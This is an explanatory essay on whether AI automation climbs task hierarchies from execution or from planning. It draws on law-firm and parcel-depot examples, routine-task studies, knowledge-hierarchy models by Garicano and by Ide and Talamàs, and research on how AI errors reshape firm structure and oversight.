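# Does AI Automation Climb Task Hierarchies from the Bottom or the Top?

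## Task hierarchies and the two directions of automation

A task hierarchy ranks work so that the higher levels set the goals and plans that the lower levels carry out. Artificial intelligence can start automating this work at the bottom, carrying out tasks while people plan and decide. It can also start at the top, planning, allocating work or giving expert advice while people carry out the tasks.

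The direction of automation matters because people at different levels of the hierarchy have different amounts of power. A person who keeps the top level chooses the goal and can refuse the result, while a person who keeps the bottom follows instructions or checks a machine's output against someone else's standard. A person can also hold the top level in name only, signing off on work they have no real means of judging. So the useful questions about any workplace are which level AI automated, who still decides, and whether that person can judge the result.

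### One contract and the terms it needs

Suppose a company that sells payroll software asks its law firm for a services agreement with a large new customer. The firm has to find out what the client needs, which may be a quick signature or strong protection if the software fails. It then chooses a position on the contested points, such as the liability cap, which is the most the seller would pay if things went wrong. Next it drafts and proofreads the agreement, and finally it signs off, which commits the firm to the document. AI is already used in this kind of work. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes large international firms working with legal-AI companies on systems that review loan documents, and many startups selling tools for drafting and revising contracts.

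Each of these steps is a task, a unit of work that produces a result and that a firm can give to a person or a machine. A job is a bundle of tasks. An associate, a salaried lawyer below the partners, may draft, proofread, call the client and train a newcomer. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the aleximas newsletter, points out that pay typically depends on how well a person does the whole bundle. A machine that takes over one task therefore changes the associate's job but does not necessarily end it.

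*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding tool, draws a distinction between planning and execution that is useful here. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covers how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write. On the contract, the client's needs and the position on the cap belong to planning, while drafting and proofreading belong to execution. Sign-off comes last in time but sits at the top of the hierarchy because it settles what counts as done.

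A judgment call is a decision on which the evidence allows more than one defensible answer. Choosing whether to offer a cap of twelve or twenty-four months' fees is a judgment call, since two good partners could differ and neither could prove the other wrong at the time, but checking whether the notice periods in clauses 4 and 19 match is not. Judgment calls are concentrated near the top of the hierarchy, but drafters make them too, for instance when they choose between a vague phrase that will get the deal signed and a precise one that the parties will argue over.

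Oversight means checking, correcting or stopping work done by someone or something else, with the knowledge and authority to do so. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an invented example of someone who checks work without knowing enough to oversee it. A junior associate, reviewing an agreement with an AI assistant, approves what looks like a standard liability cap. The junior doesn't recognize that the client belongs to a class with its own fixed terms. The partner does, and rewrites the clause to raise the cap from twelve months' fees to twenty-four.

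The European Union's AI Act includes a similar test for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system's design must let those people do, including interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. These design duties do not apply yet. They take effect in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

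An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal between human instructions. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) contrasts agents with older software. A rule-based bot can take an invoice from an email and enter its figures in another system, following steps that people wrote in advance. A text generator produces text when prompted and then waits. An agent told to prepare a first draft from the client's last three agreements might open the files, compare the clauses, choose a structure, write the draft and check its cross-references before anyone looks at it. Several of those steps involve decisions, so an agent can move up the hierarchy in a way that the invoice bot cannot.

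Automation means that AI does the task, and augmentation means that a person does it with AI's help. If software proofreads the agreement and nobody rereads it, the firm has automated proofreading. If an associate asks for three wordings of the cap and then writes a fourth, the software has augmented the drafting. David Autor's *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes automation from collaboration by what happens to expertise. Automation removes the need for expertise but may leave the labor, as in ride-hailing, whereas collaboration removes supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting. This distinction is useful for thinking about hierarchies because it allows for people who remain employed and busy after software takes over the part of their work that required expertise.

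Exposure is an estimate of how much of a task or occupation AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it there. Contract lawyers can score high even in a firm that has never bought an AI tool. A score of "80% exposed" does not mean that 80% of a job will disappear, though aleximas complains that people who hear the figure tend to picture that.

### Three ladders

Disputes about whether AI "starts at the bottom" often go wrong because people have different hierarchies in mind. One orders the levels within a single piece of work, from the client's needs down to proofreading. Another ranks the people in a law firm, from partners, who own the business and answer for its work, through associates to paralegals, who support the lawyers but are not lawyers. A third ranks occupations across the whole economy by pay and education, and even the newest associate is near the top of that one.

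The levels of a task hierarchy overlap with the layers of a firm but don't match them. The partner in the liability-cap scene caught an error, chose a new position and then rewrote the clause, so one person at one layer of the firm worked at several levels in a single evening. A paralegal who decides in which order to check forty documents is also planning, on a small scale. A whole hierarchy can also be one step in a larger one. For the payroll company, the entire contract is execution, one step in a plan to win a customer, and the partner's choice about the cap is a detail within that step. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) describes corporate legal departments that divide work among in-house lawyers, cheaper outside providers and premium firms. In the paper's model, the client also decides, matter by matter, whether its outside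 lawyers may use AI, so the top of the hierarchy may lie outside the firm.

The same piece of software can therefore land at different heights on each ladder.

| What AI does | Level of the work | Layer of the firm whose task it takes | Rank of that occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreads the agreement | Bottom | Paralegals, new associates | Middle to high |
| Drafts the clauses | Execution | Associates | High |
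| Recommends a cap, which an associate writes up | Planning | Partners | High |
| Assigns documents and deadlines to paralegals | Planning | Paralegals' supervisor | Middle |

AI that drafts clauses automates a low-level task in a high-ranking occupation, so it affects highly educated workers first even though it does only routine work. Software that assigns documents and deadlines does roughly the reverse. It takes over a planning task from a supervisor with middling pay, and the people who then work to its schedule are the lowest-paid legal staff.

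### The bottom-up claim and the top-down claim

Bottom-up automation means that AI takes over execution first and planning later, if at all. The term refers to levels of work, not to layers of the firm or to pay. In the contract example, software would proofread and then draft, while lawyers would still talk with the client, choose the position and sign. A reader's comment under the aleximas post gives the popular version for professional services: administration disappears first, AI then helps with analysis, and strategy comes last. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which presents a system of legal agents, describes lawyers' time shifting from assembling documents to reviewing a draft and exercising whatever legal judgment remains.

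Part of the intuition that automation starts at the bottom is that low-level work is easier to check. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can scrutinize a low-level goal before, during or just after its execution, whereas a strategic goal is hard to prove wrong even some time afterwards. Rereading will catch a bad cross-reference, but a badly chosen cap may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, or forever. Organizations also perform small operations far more often than they set strategy, so they produce far more examples of small operations on which to train a machine. This intuition resembles the older account of computers and routine work, in which machines take over tasks that follow explicit rules. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) applies the intuition to hiring, hypothesizing that firms will more readily use AI instead of another entry-level employee when the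 tasks are standardized and clearly structured than when they are complex.

Accountability also supports the bottom-up claim. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) treats a legal draft and an executed contract position as separate products because a lawyer can review and edit the draft, while the executed position carries professional responsibility that cannot transfer to a tool. In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the top two tiers of oversight cover goal-setting and the decisions that rules require an accountable person to sign, such as medical sign-offs and court rulings. Better models would weaken the arguments from checking and from data, but they would not remove a rule that a named person must sign. Such a rule guarantees only a signature, though, and a partner who signs forty AI drafts a day may be exercising very little oversight.

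In top-down automation, AI takes over planning, allocation or expert advice first, while people carry out the work. In the contract example, software would recommend the cap and explain why, and an inexperienced junior would write it up, call the customer and collect the signatures.

Automation may also start at the top, because expert knowledge is scarce. In a law firm, few partners know what cap a given customer will accept, and each can attend only one meeting at a time. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm as a knowledge hierarchy in which workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to more knowledgeable "solvers". They argue that because AI learns from examples, it can acquire tacit knowledge, which experts have but cannot write down as rules. A firm can then run that knowledge on as many computers as it can rent. They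 call a firm with an AI solver and human workers "top-automated", and a firm with a human solver and AI workers "bottom-automated". Carrying out the work may still require physical presence, a license or a relationship with the client, as when a lawyer meets a client or appears in court.

Caution can also lead firms to automate from the top. Many organizations will let AI advise before they let it act, because a person then decides whether to act on the advice. Ide and Talamàs call AI non-autonomous when technology or regulation restricts it to giving advice, and such AI can, by definition, serve only as a solver. So a firm that lets all its junior staff ask its AI what to do, but forbids the AI to send anything to a client, has automated from the top.

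Whether that firm has given anything up depends on what "top" means, and the two claims partly use the word in different senses. The top may be the position with the most knowledge or the one with final authority. A partner has both, while a solver supplies knowledge when asked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends that AI advise on high-level goals so that people continue to choose them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* likewise leaves the authority to set and revise the goal with a human principal, while AI contributes analysis. On this view, an AI adviser has not taken over any of the decisions.

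*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. The paper distinguishes delegating execution from delegating governance, which means determining the current goal, the criteria, the next step, the stopping point and the final judgment. AI may gain influence over governance by framing the problem or proposing the criteria, even if its share of the work hardly changes. For example, if an associate asks the software for the five main risks in the payroll deal, the software drafts no clause and makes no decision, but the partner will probably never hear about a sixth risk without knowing enough to ask.

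### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models show what would follow from stated assumptions. They are useful for identifying which assumption a conclusion depends on, such as whether AI can work alone, but they cannot establish that the assumption holds in a real firm. Ide and Talamàs analyze two cases, AI that can do whatever a person of equal knowledge can do and AI that can only advise, and note that most applications fall somewhere between them.

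Exposure scores rate tasks or occupations by what AI could do to them. They can cover an entire economy, including occupations where hardly anyone uses AI yet. A score might reflect AI's ability to draft a liability clause, but not whether any firm allows this or who signs afterwards. Autor adds that exposure to automation is not a sufficient statistic for either automation or collaboration, so a high score alone does not show whether a worker's expertise will still be needed.

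Usage data record what people actually ask AI to do. They are the closest thing to a direct view of who plans and who executes, because a transcript contains both the instructions and the response. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see whether anyone used the resulting code, that it relied on a model to classify each transcript, and that it excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total. Such data also cover only people who chose to use the tool, and the company that publishes the data sells the tool.

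Payrolls and other employment records count people by occupation, age or seniority. They can show that law firms are hiring fewer associates, but not which tasks associates no longer do, and a drop in hiring may owe more to interest rates or weak demand than to software. These records also track the layers of firms and the ranking of occupations, so using them as evidence about levels of work requires an assumption about who does what. Surveys of managers add information about intentions, which the records lack, though *Will AI Replace Juniors?* states that its estimates capture the effects managers perceive, not the effect of AI on actual employment.

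In experiments, researchers randomly choose who gets AI and who doesn't, so a difference between the two groups has a clear cause. Unlike payroll data, experiments can test whether a lawyer with AI advice makes a better decision about the cap, and whether the lawyer notices when the advice is bad. But researchers need tasks they can score, and judgment calls are by definition hard to score. An experiment lasting a few hours or weeks also cannot show how a firm would rearrange its partners, associates and paralegals after several years with the tool.

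## Computers and routine work, 1970s to 2010s

Economists have had decades to measure the last large wave of automation, and it fits neither the bottom-up nor the top-down claim well. From the 1970s on, computers took over tasks that follow fixed rules, such as adding up accounts, connecting telephone calls and repeating one movement on an assembly line. Clerks and factory workers, who earned mid-level wages, had done much of this work. Managers kept planning, and drivers and cleaners, who carry out other people's plans for less pay, mostly kept their tasks too.

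### The tasks computers took

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Easy or frequent tasks can therefore be nonroutine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled amount on a check, but both tasks count as nonroutine because in 2003 nobody could write out the rules for doing them.

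| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | A bookkeeper's calculations; connecting telephone calls | Solving a new problem; persuading or managing people |
| Manual | Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line | Driving a car through city traffic |

Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, both cognitive and manual. They expected people who do nonroutine cognitive work to become more productive because computers make the information they use easier to get. For example, lawyers do better legal research when they can search more widely. They expected little effect on nonroutine manual work. Firms can also reorganize work so that machines can do more of it. Cash machines cannot verify signatures or make conversation, but they took over many of bank tellers' tasks.

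They used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They chose one rating for each kind of task, splitting nonroutine cognitive work into analytic and interactive. They then attached the ratings to census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998, and converted each rating to a percentile in the 1960 ranking, so the 1960 average was 50.

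Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual work fell by 4.3. The average for nonroutine analytic work rose by 6.8 points and the average for nonroutine interactive work rose by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s.

The interactive rating measures how much an occupation involves directing, controlling and planning activities, so the largest shift in the study was towards planning. That shift alone would fit bottom-up automation, but computers did not eliminate the large amount of nonroutine manual work that is also at the bottom of the hierarchy. The share of this work fell in every decade, but fastest in the 1960s and much more slowly once computers had spread.

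Autor and colleagues attribute the shifts to computers, and not just to a better-educated workforce, for several reasons. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points larger than another's in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 points higher in computer use by 1997. Industries that computerized fast shifted away from routine work in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s but had shown no such pattern in the 1960s. The shift also appeared among workers with the same schooling and within single occupations, such as secretaries, whose work moved up the hierarchy. In 1976 a Department of Labor handbook described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties. By 2000 it described them as training new staff, doing research online and handling responsibilities that once belonged to managers.

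The size of the effect is less certain. Task shifts could account for about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, but Autor and colleagues call the calculation illustrative because it treats computers as an outside cause, although firms choose their computers and tasks together. The results also depend on the choice of ratings, a weakness that AI exposure scores share. When the team tried broader combinations of ratings, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

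### Job polarization

Job polarization means that employment grows in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrinks in those in between. According to the routine-task account, this happens because rule-based work was concentrated in office and factory jobs that paid middling wages, while nonroutine work was either well paid, like management, or badly paid, like cleaning.

In the United States, the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers describe large gains at both ends of the wage distribution between 2000 and 2010, much weaker polarization from 2010 to 2016, and none since (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Changing US Labor Market*, 2024). Their *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) finds that employment has now declined in low-paid as well as middle-paid occupations and grown only in highly paid ones. Retail sales jobs fell by 25 percent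 in a decade, probably because of better technology for selling online, while the share of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has risen by more than half since 2010. Critics of the routine-task account add that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, too early for computers to be the whole cause.

Polarization concerns pay rather than levels of work. Bookkeepers earned more than office cleaners and less than managers, but they did not plan the cleaners' work.

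### A threshold among ten tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. They order the tasks by labor's comparative advantage, meaning how productive workers are compared with machines at each one. Machines do the tasks below a threshold and people do the rest.

Suppose W is the hourly wage, R is the hourly cost of a machine, and γ<sub>L</sub>(z) and γ<sub>K</sub>(z) are the amounts of task z that a worker and a machine complete in an hour. If the technology for task z exists, the firm uses it when

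R / γ<sub>K</sub>(z) < W / γ<sub>L</sub>(z),

that is, when the machine is cheaper per unit of work. The machine need not be better. A dispatcher who earns $30 an hour and plans six delivery routes in that time costs $5 a route. A slow computer that plans two routes an hour and costs $3 an hour to run does it for $1.50.

Take a parcel depot with ten tasks, in order of labor's comparative advantage:

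1. Adding up charges
2. Printing labels
3. Sorting parcels by postcode
4. Choosing each van's route
5. Assigning drivers to shifts
6. Driving
7. Carrying parcels to the door
8. Calming an angry customer
9. Winning a business account
10. Deciding whether to open a second depot

The tasks have equal weight, so each accounts for a tenth of spending however cheap it becomes. Machines start with tasks 1 to 3, so workers receive 70 of every 100 units of output.

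Now the depot buys software for tasks 4 and 5. Workers are left with five of the ten tasks, so their share drops from 70 percent to 50. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The productivity effect offsets part of the loss. If the software halves the cost of both tasks, the same total spending buys about 15 percent more deliveries. Workers then receive half of 115, or about 57, down from 70. To break even, they would need output to reach 140, which would require software that did the two tasks for less than a fifth of what the workers had cost.

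Workers recover mainly through the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the model, new tasks replace the oldest ones. For example, customers might start paying and printing labels at home, which eliminates tasks 1 and 2, while the depot adds task 11 (handling returns) and task 12 (correcting errors in the routing software's maps).

| Stage | Machines do | Workers do | Output | Workers receive |
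|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–3 | 4–10 | 100 | 70 |
| Software takes routes and shifts | 1–5 | 6–10 | 115 | 57 |
| New tasks appear | 3–5 | 6–12 | 115 | 80 |

Clerical work was once a new task of this kind. Autor and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century office technology sharply raised demand for clerks, and that computers later automated much of their work. Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

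The ten tasks are not ordered by their place in a hierarchy. Choosing routes and assigning shifts are planning tasks, and drivers carry out the plans, yet in the depot machines do this planning and people still drive. The decision about a second depot, which is at the top of the hierarchy, also stays with a person. If self-driving vans were cheap and routing programs expensive, the same model would assign the driving to a machine and the choice of routes to a person. The condition for using a machine contains two costs and two productivities, but no term for whether a task sets goals or follows them. It is consistent with both bottom-up and top-down automation, so using the model to argue for either one requires facts about relative costs. The simple version of the model also leaves out interdependent steps, where a mistake in one task spoils the next.

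### Where decisions moved

Computers also changed who made which decisions among the people who remained. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) distinguish between information technology, which makes it easier for people to find things out for themselves, and communication technology, which makes it easier to ask someone else.

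Their theory treats the firm as a knowledge hierarchy, which has to balance the cost of training front-line workers against the cost of answering their questions. When information becomes cheaper, firms gain by letting these workers learn and decide more, whereas cheaper communication makes it better for them to ask their managers. In one of the paper's examples, nurses with better information can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. In another, ambassadors once decided on war and peace because their governments were weeks away, but now take instructions from home.

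To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers, matched with records of the software their firms used. The sample covered about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether production workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks.

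Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software joins a company's records of orders, stocks, machines and finances in one system. Plant managers in firms with ERP scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on autonomy than those in otherwise similar firms. In firms with an intranet, a private network linking offices and plants, they scored about 0.19 lower. Workers with computer-assisted design and manufacturing tools had more say over their work, and their plant managers had more people reporting to them. Workers in firms with intranets had less autonomy, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

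Firms choose their software, so a firm that already trusted its plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, is based. Among firms in continental Europe, one twice as far away as another was about 24 percent less likely to have ERP, presumably for reasons unrelated to how much it trusted its managers. Estimates based only on the differences in adoption linked to distance again showed that ERP moved decisions down to plant managers.

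The effects are modest. Spreading ERP to another 20 percent of firms would raise the average autonomy of plant managers by about 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues call this substantial because the share of graduates would have to rise 38 percent to have the same effect, but that comparison may only show that education is weakly related to autonomy.

They also argue that their results conflict with the automation account. If machines had simply removed routine tasks from the people at the bottom, those people should have ended up with less autonomy, but they had more. The two studies are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Autor and colleagues measured what work people did, while the survey measured who controlled it, and a machinist can lose the repetitive part of the job to a computer and gain a say over the rest.

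The reason a decision moved matters as much for oversight as the direction it moved. With ERP, plant managers gained both the authority to make an investment and the figures to judge it. Intranets allowed headquarters to take that decision from a manager who could inspect the machine in person, and headquarters then had to rely on what the plant reported.

### Knowledge that nobody could write down

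In these decades, computers could take over a task only if a programmer knew the rules for doing it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had explained in 1966 why people often cannot state such rules: "We can know more than we can tell." He observed that a thorough course in the theory of the motorcar does not replace a driver's skill. People acquire such tacit knowledge by practice. Autor and colleagues used this idea to define nonroutine tasks, and Autor still uses it in lectures from 2026 to distinguish AI from earlier computing.

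A system that learns from examples does not need anyone to spell out the rules. To build one that reads handwritten amounts on checks, for instance, engineers collect many images and label each with the correct figure. The system starts with a nearly random guess, compares it with the label and adjusts its internal numbers slightly so that the next guess is closer. After enough rounds, it can read amounts it has never seen. Pattern-recognizing software of this kind existed in 2003, but Autor and colleagues judged that it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

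Computers used to need explicit rules, which protected work that relies on tacit knowledge at both ends of the pay scale, such as driving and managing. Learning from examples weakens that protection at both ends, so it does not settle which end AI will automate first. In terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, it raises machines' productivity on tasks where it used to be close to zero, which changes how tasks rank by machines' productivity relative to workers'.

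Learning needs examples and a way to tell good results from bad ones, which is part of why the bottom-up claim puts strategy last. But planning can leave more examples than execution does. A dispatcher's records may hold thousands of past routes with their delivery times, and almost nothing about how the driver got a heavy box up a narrow staircase.

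## Models of the firm: AI as front-line worker or as expert

Once a machine can learn skills that used to take a person years of practice, a firm can either put it on the front line with a human expert to help it, or keep people on the front line and let them consult the machine. Economists have compared these arrangements using models of knowledge hierarchies, which consist of workers and solvers.

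### How many workers one expert can support

The basic model comes from Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). He assumed that matching a problem with someone who knows how to solve it is costly. A hierarchy is then a natural way to organize knowledge, because production workers can learn to solve the most common or easiest problems while specialists handle the exceptions.

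In the version used by later papers, each worker takes on one job a day, and each job contains a problem. The problem's difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and nobody knows it until somebody tries to solve the problem. A worker with knowledge z can solve any problem with a difficulty up to z, so z is the share of jobs the worker can finish unaided. On the other jobs, the worker asks a solver. Each question takes a fraction h of the solver's day, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The worker finishes the job if the solver knows the answer, and otherwise the job produces nothing.

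A team of n workers asks n(1 − z) questions a day, which take up hn(1 − z) of the solver's day. A firm that wants to keep its solver fully busy therefore chooses n so that

h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

This number is the span of control. Suppose the payroll-software company runs a support desk where workers can settle 60 percent of customers' problems (z = 0.6), a question takes a fifth of the solver's day (h = 0.2), and the solver can settle 90 percent of all problems. The span is 1 / (0.2 × 0.4) = 12.5 workers. Each day they finish 7.5 of their 12.5 jobs alone and ask the solver about the other five. The solver settles 3.75 of these, and the remaining 1.25 jobs fail. The team completes 11.25 jobs a day, whereas the same 13.5 people working separately would complete 8.4.

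The hierarchy raises output by about a third in this invented case. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organization of US lawyers to estimate that hierarchies raise output in the legal industry by at least 30 percent.

The span depends only on how often workers need help and how long each answer takes, not on the solver's own knowledge. It doubles to 25 if workers can solve 80 percent of problems themselves. The formula also ignores queues. In a real team of twelve or thirteen, questions arrive in bunches, so the solver is sometimes idle and sometimes has a line of people waiting, which makes 12.5 an upper limit.

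### The same team with AI in it

The support desk could use AI in either role.

| Workers (knowledge) | Solver (knowledge) | Workers per solver | Jobs completed per solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (0.6) | Person (0.9) | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| AI (0.6) | Person (0.9) | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| AI (0.8) | Person (0.9) | 25 | 22.5 |
| People (0.6) | AI (0.9) | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| People (0.6) | AI (0.8) | 12.5 | 10 |

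If the AI knows as much as the people it replaces, output doesn't change in either role, but different people keep their jobs. One human expert remains when AI replaces the workers, and spends the day on the five hardest problems, whereas a dozen human workers remain when AI replaces the expert. Better AI workers increase the span of control, which is the number of workers one expert can support, while a better AI solver raises every worker's success rate without changing the span.

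The two teams also differ in how well their people can judge the AI's work. The human solver never sees the 7.5 jobs that the AI workers complete by themselves. The human workers see every job, but they consult the AI only about problems they couldn't solve, so they have little basis for judging its answers. Neither limitation matters in this version of the model because the AI either solves a problem or plainly fails to, and never gives a wrong answer.

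The table shows the mechanism with everyone's occupation and pay held fixed. But a dozen displaced support workers would look for other jobs, wages would shift, and some people would find it worthwhile to become solvers or to stop being solvers. The table does not show the resulting equilibrium, a set of wages and job choices at which no firm could gain by rearranging its staff.

### Who gains in equilibrium

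Ide and Talamàs work out that equilibrium for an economy in which people's knowledge ranges from 0 to 1. Firms can use a person alone, an AI agent alone, an all-human team, a human solver with AI workers, or an AI solver with human workers. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and every firm can rent them.

Computing power is so abundant that there are more AI agents than people can work with. Some agents therefore work alone, which sets the rent for an agent. An agent that knows enough to finish 60 percent of jobs alone rents for the value of 0.6 jobs a day, because a firm using it alone would earn that much.

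Before AI arrives, the less knowledgeable people are workers and the more knowledgeable are solvers. The best solvers team up with the best workers, who need help less often and so allow bigger teams. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, found that the hierarchy itself narrows pay gaps among workers and widens them among the most skilled.

Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it has the knowledge of someone who was a worker before AI arrived. Basic AI is cheap front-line labor, so demand for solvers rises and the better human workers become solvers. The best solvers switch to supervising AI agents, which are now the most knowledgeable workers available. People who remain workers get help from newly promoted solvers, who know less than their old solvers did, so these workers complete fewer jobs.

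Advanced AI knows as much as someone who was a solver before AI arrived. Firms can now rent expertise cheaply, and the least knowledgeable people take their questions to the AI. Solvers who know less than the AI lose that role, and the marginal ones go back to routine work. The direction in which AI moves people therefore depends on how much it knows compared with them. The same system may be basic in a rich country, where solvers need to know a lot, and advanced in a poorer one.

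Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with people spread evenly over the range of knowledge, questions that take half a solver's day, and AI with knowledge of either 0.425 or 0.85. Before AI, people below about 0.76 are workers and the rest are solvers. Solving their equations for this case gives the following pay, measured in jobs a day.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
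|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that can work alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that can work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI that can only advise | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI that can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The most knowledgeable person can answer two questions a day and gets every answer right, which adds two completed jobs. AI agents cost only what they would produce alone, so their supervisor keeps everything the answers add. She kept only 1.58 before because she had to pay human workers more than they would have produced alone. This gain depends on questions being fairly quick to answer. An earlier version of the paper shows that AI can harm the most knowledgeable when answers take longer.

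Basic AI has two opposing effects on the least knowledgeable workers. The solver who helps them has a knowledge of about 0.53 instead of 0.76, so more of their jobs fail. But that solver also earns about 0.53 instead of 0.81, which leaves more of the output for the workers. The first effect is larger, so these workers lose overall. Once the AI's knowledge passes about 0.71, the second effect becomes larger and they gain too.

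The people certain to lose are those with the same knowledge as the AI, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them. With basic AI, pay for someone with knowledge of 0.425 falls from 0.58 to 0.43. With advanced AI, pay for someone with knowledge of 0.85, previously one of the experts, falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

The results change if the AI can only advise. AI agents that aren't advising anyone have no other use, so their rent falls to zero and the least knowledgeable workers get expert help for free. The most knowledgeable people have no AI workers to supervise, and the AI may compete with them as an adviser. They always earn less than they would with AI that can work alone, and if the AI does compete with them, they also earn less than they would with no AI.

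Advice-only AI is therefore best for the people at the bottom, but total output is lower because some computing power goes unused. Ide and Talamàs present this as a trade-off for regulators who want to limit AI's autonomy. How much a limit would reduce output depends on how many worthwhile jobs AI agents could actually do alone, and the assumption of abundant compute makes that number large.

Ide and Talamàs's result helps explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Experiments in which novices gain most have mostly tested AI that advises people, whereas job advertisements suggest that firms see AI as a substitute for less knowledgeable staff. The evidence that firms are reorganizing as the model predicts is anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of lawyers who handle mergers, in which juniors had moved on to client work and legal analysis after AI took over document review.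 They also cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners. Both findings fit the model's predictions for basic AI, but they could have several other explanations.

### AI that makes mistakes

Some wrong answers from AI systems look right, and somebody has to find them. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) includes this problem in its model of the knowledge hierarchy.

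The model has a single firm whose experts can solve every problem. The firm chooses how knowledgeable its entry-level workers should be. More knowledgeable workers cost more, at a rising rate, but they ask fewer questions, so the firm spends less on experts. AI can automate or augment work at either the worker level or the expert level, which gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who finds its errors | Knowledge required of new workers |
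|---|---|---|---|
| Worker level, automation | Completes the easier tasks | Workers | Rises |
| Worker level, augmentation | Helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge | Experts | Falls |
| Expert level, automation | Answers workers' questions | Experts | Falls on adoption, then stays put |
| Expert level, augmentation | Speeds up experts' answers | Experts | Falls |

Under worker-level automation, human workers check everything the AI produces and redo whatever is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that checking and then redoing a task takes longer than doing it by hand, so the firm gains only if errors are rare enough. Workers can check only what they understand, so if the AI does the easiest 80 percent of tasks, every worker must be able to solve at least those tasks.

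The firm also has a reason to require more knowledge than that minimum. It now needs fewer workers, so paying each of them for extra knowledge costs less in total and still saves the same amount of experts' time. A more reliable AI can raise the knowledge required further, because it leaves less rework and the firm needs even fewer workers.

In the other three arrangements, help becomes cheaper and the firm hires people who know less. Once a firm adopts expert-level automation, however, a more capable AI doesn't change how much workers need to know to be hired. Hiring a slightly less knowledgeable worker saves on wages, but it also sends more questions to the AI, and an expert has to check each of those answers. Neither the saving nor the cost of checking depends on how many harder questions the AI could also answer.

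Xu and colleagues report that in all four arrangements the span of control first narrows and then widens as AI improves. Their equations show how this happens under worker-level automation. Suppose that the AI gets one task in five wrong, and that wages and times are those in one of their illustrations, where a check takes 0.4 of the time needed to do a task by hand and redoing a task takes 0.8.

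| Share of tasks the AI does | Workers per 100 tasks | Knowledge required | Experts per 100 tasks | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.41 | 30 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 82 | 0.49 | 25 | 3.25 |
| 60% | 74 | 0.60 | 20 | 3.68 |
| 80% | 65 | 0.80 | 10 | 6.48 |

The number of experts falls in every row. The span narrows slightly at first only because the firm sheds workers even faster. Xu and colleagues conclude that demand for senior staff may hold steady or even rise in the early stages, and they connect this to the recent fall in junior hiring. Under worker-level automation, however, their equations rule out a rise in that demand unless the firm takes on more work, because more knowledgeable workers always ask fewer questions.

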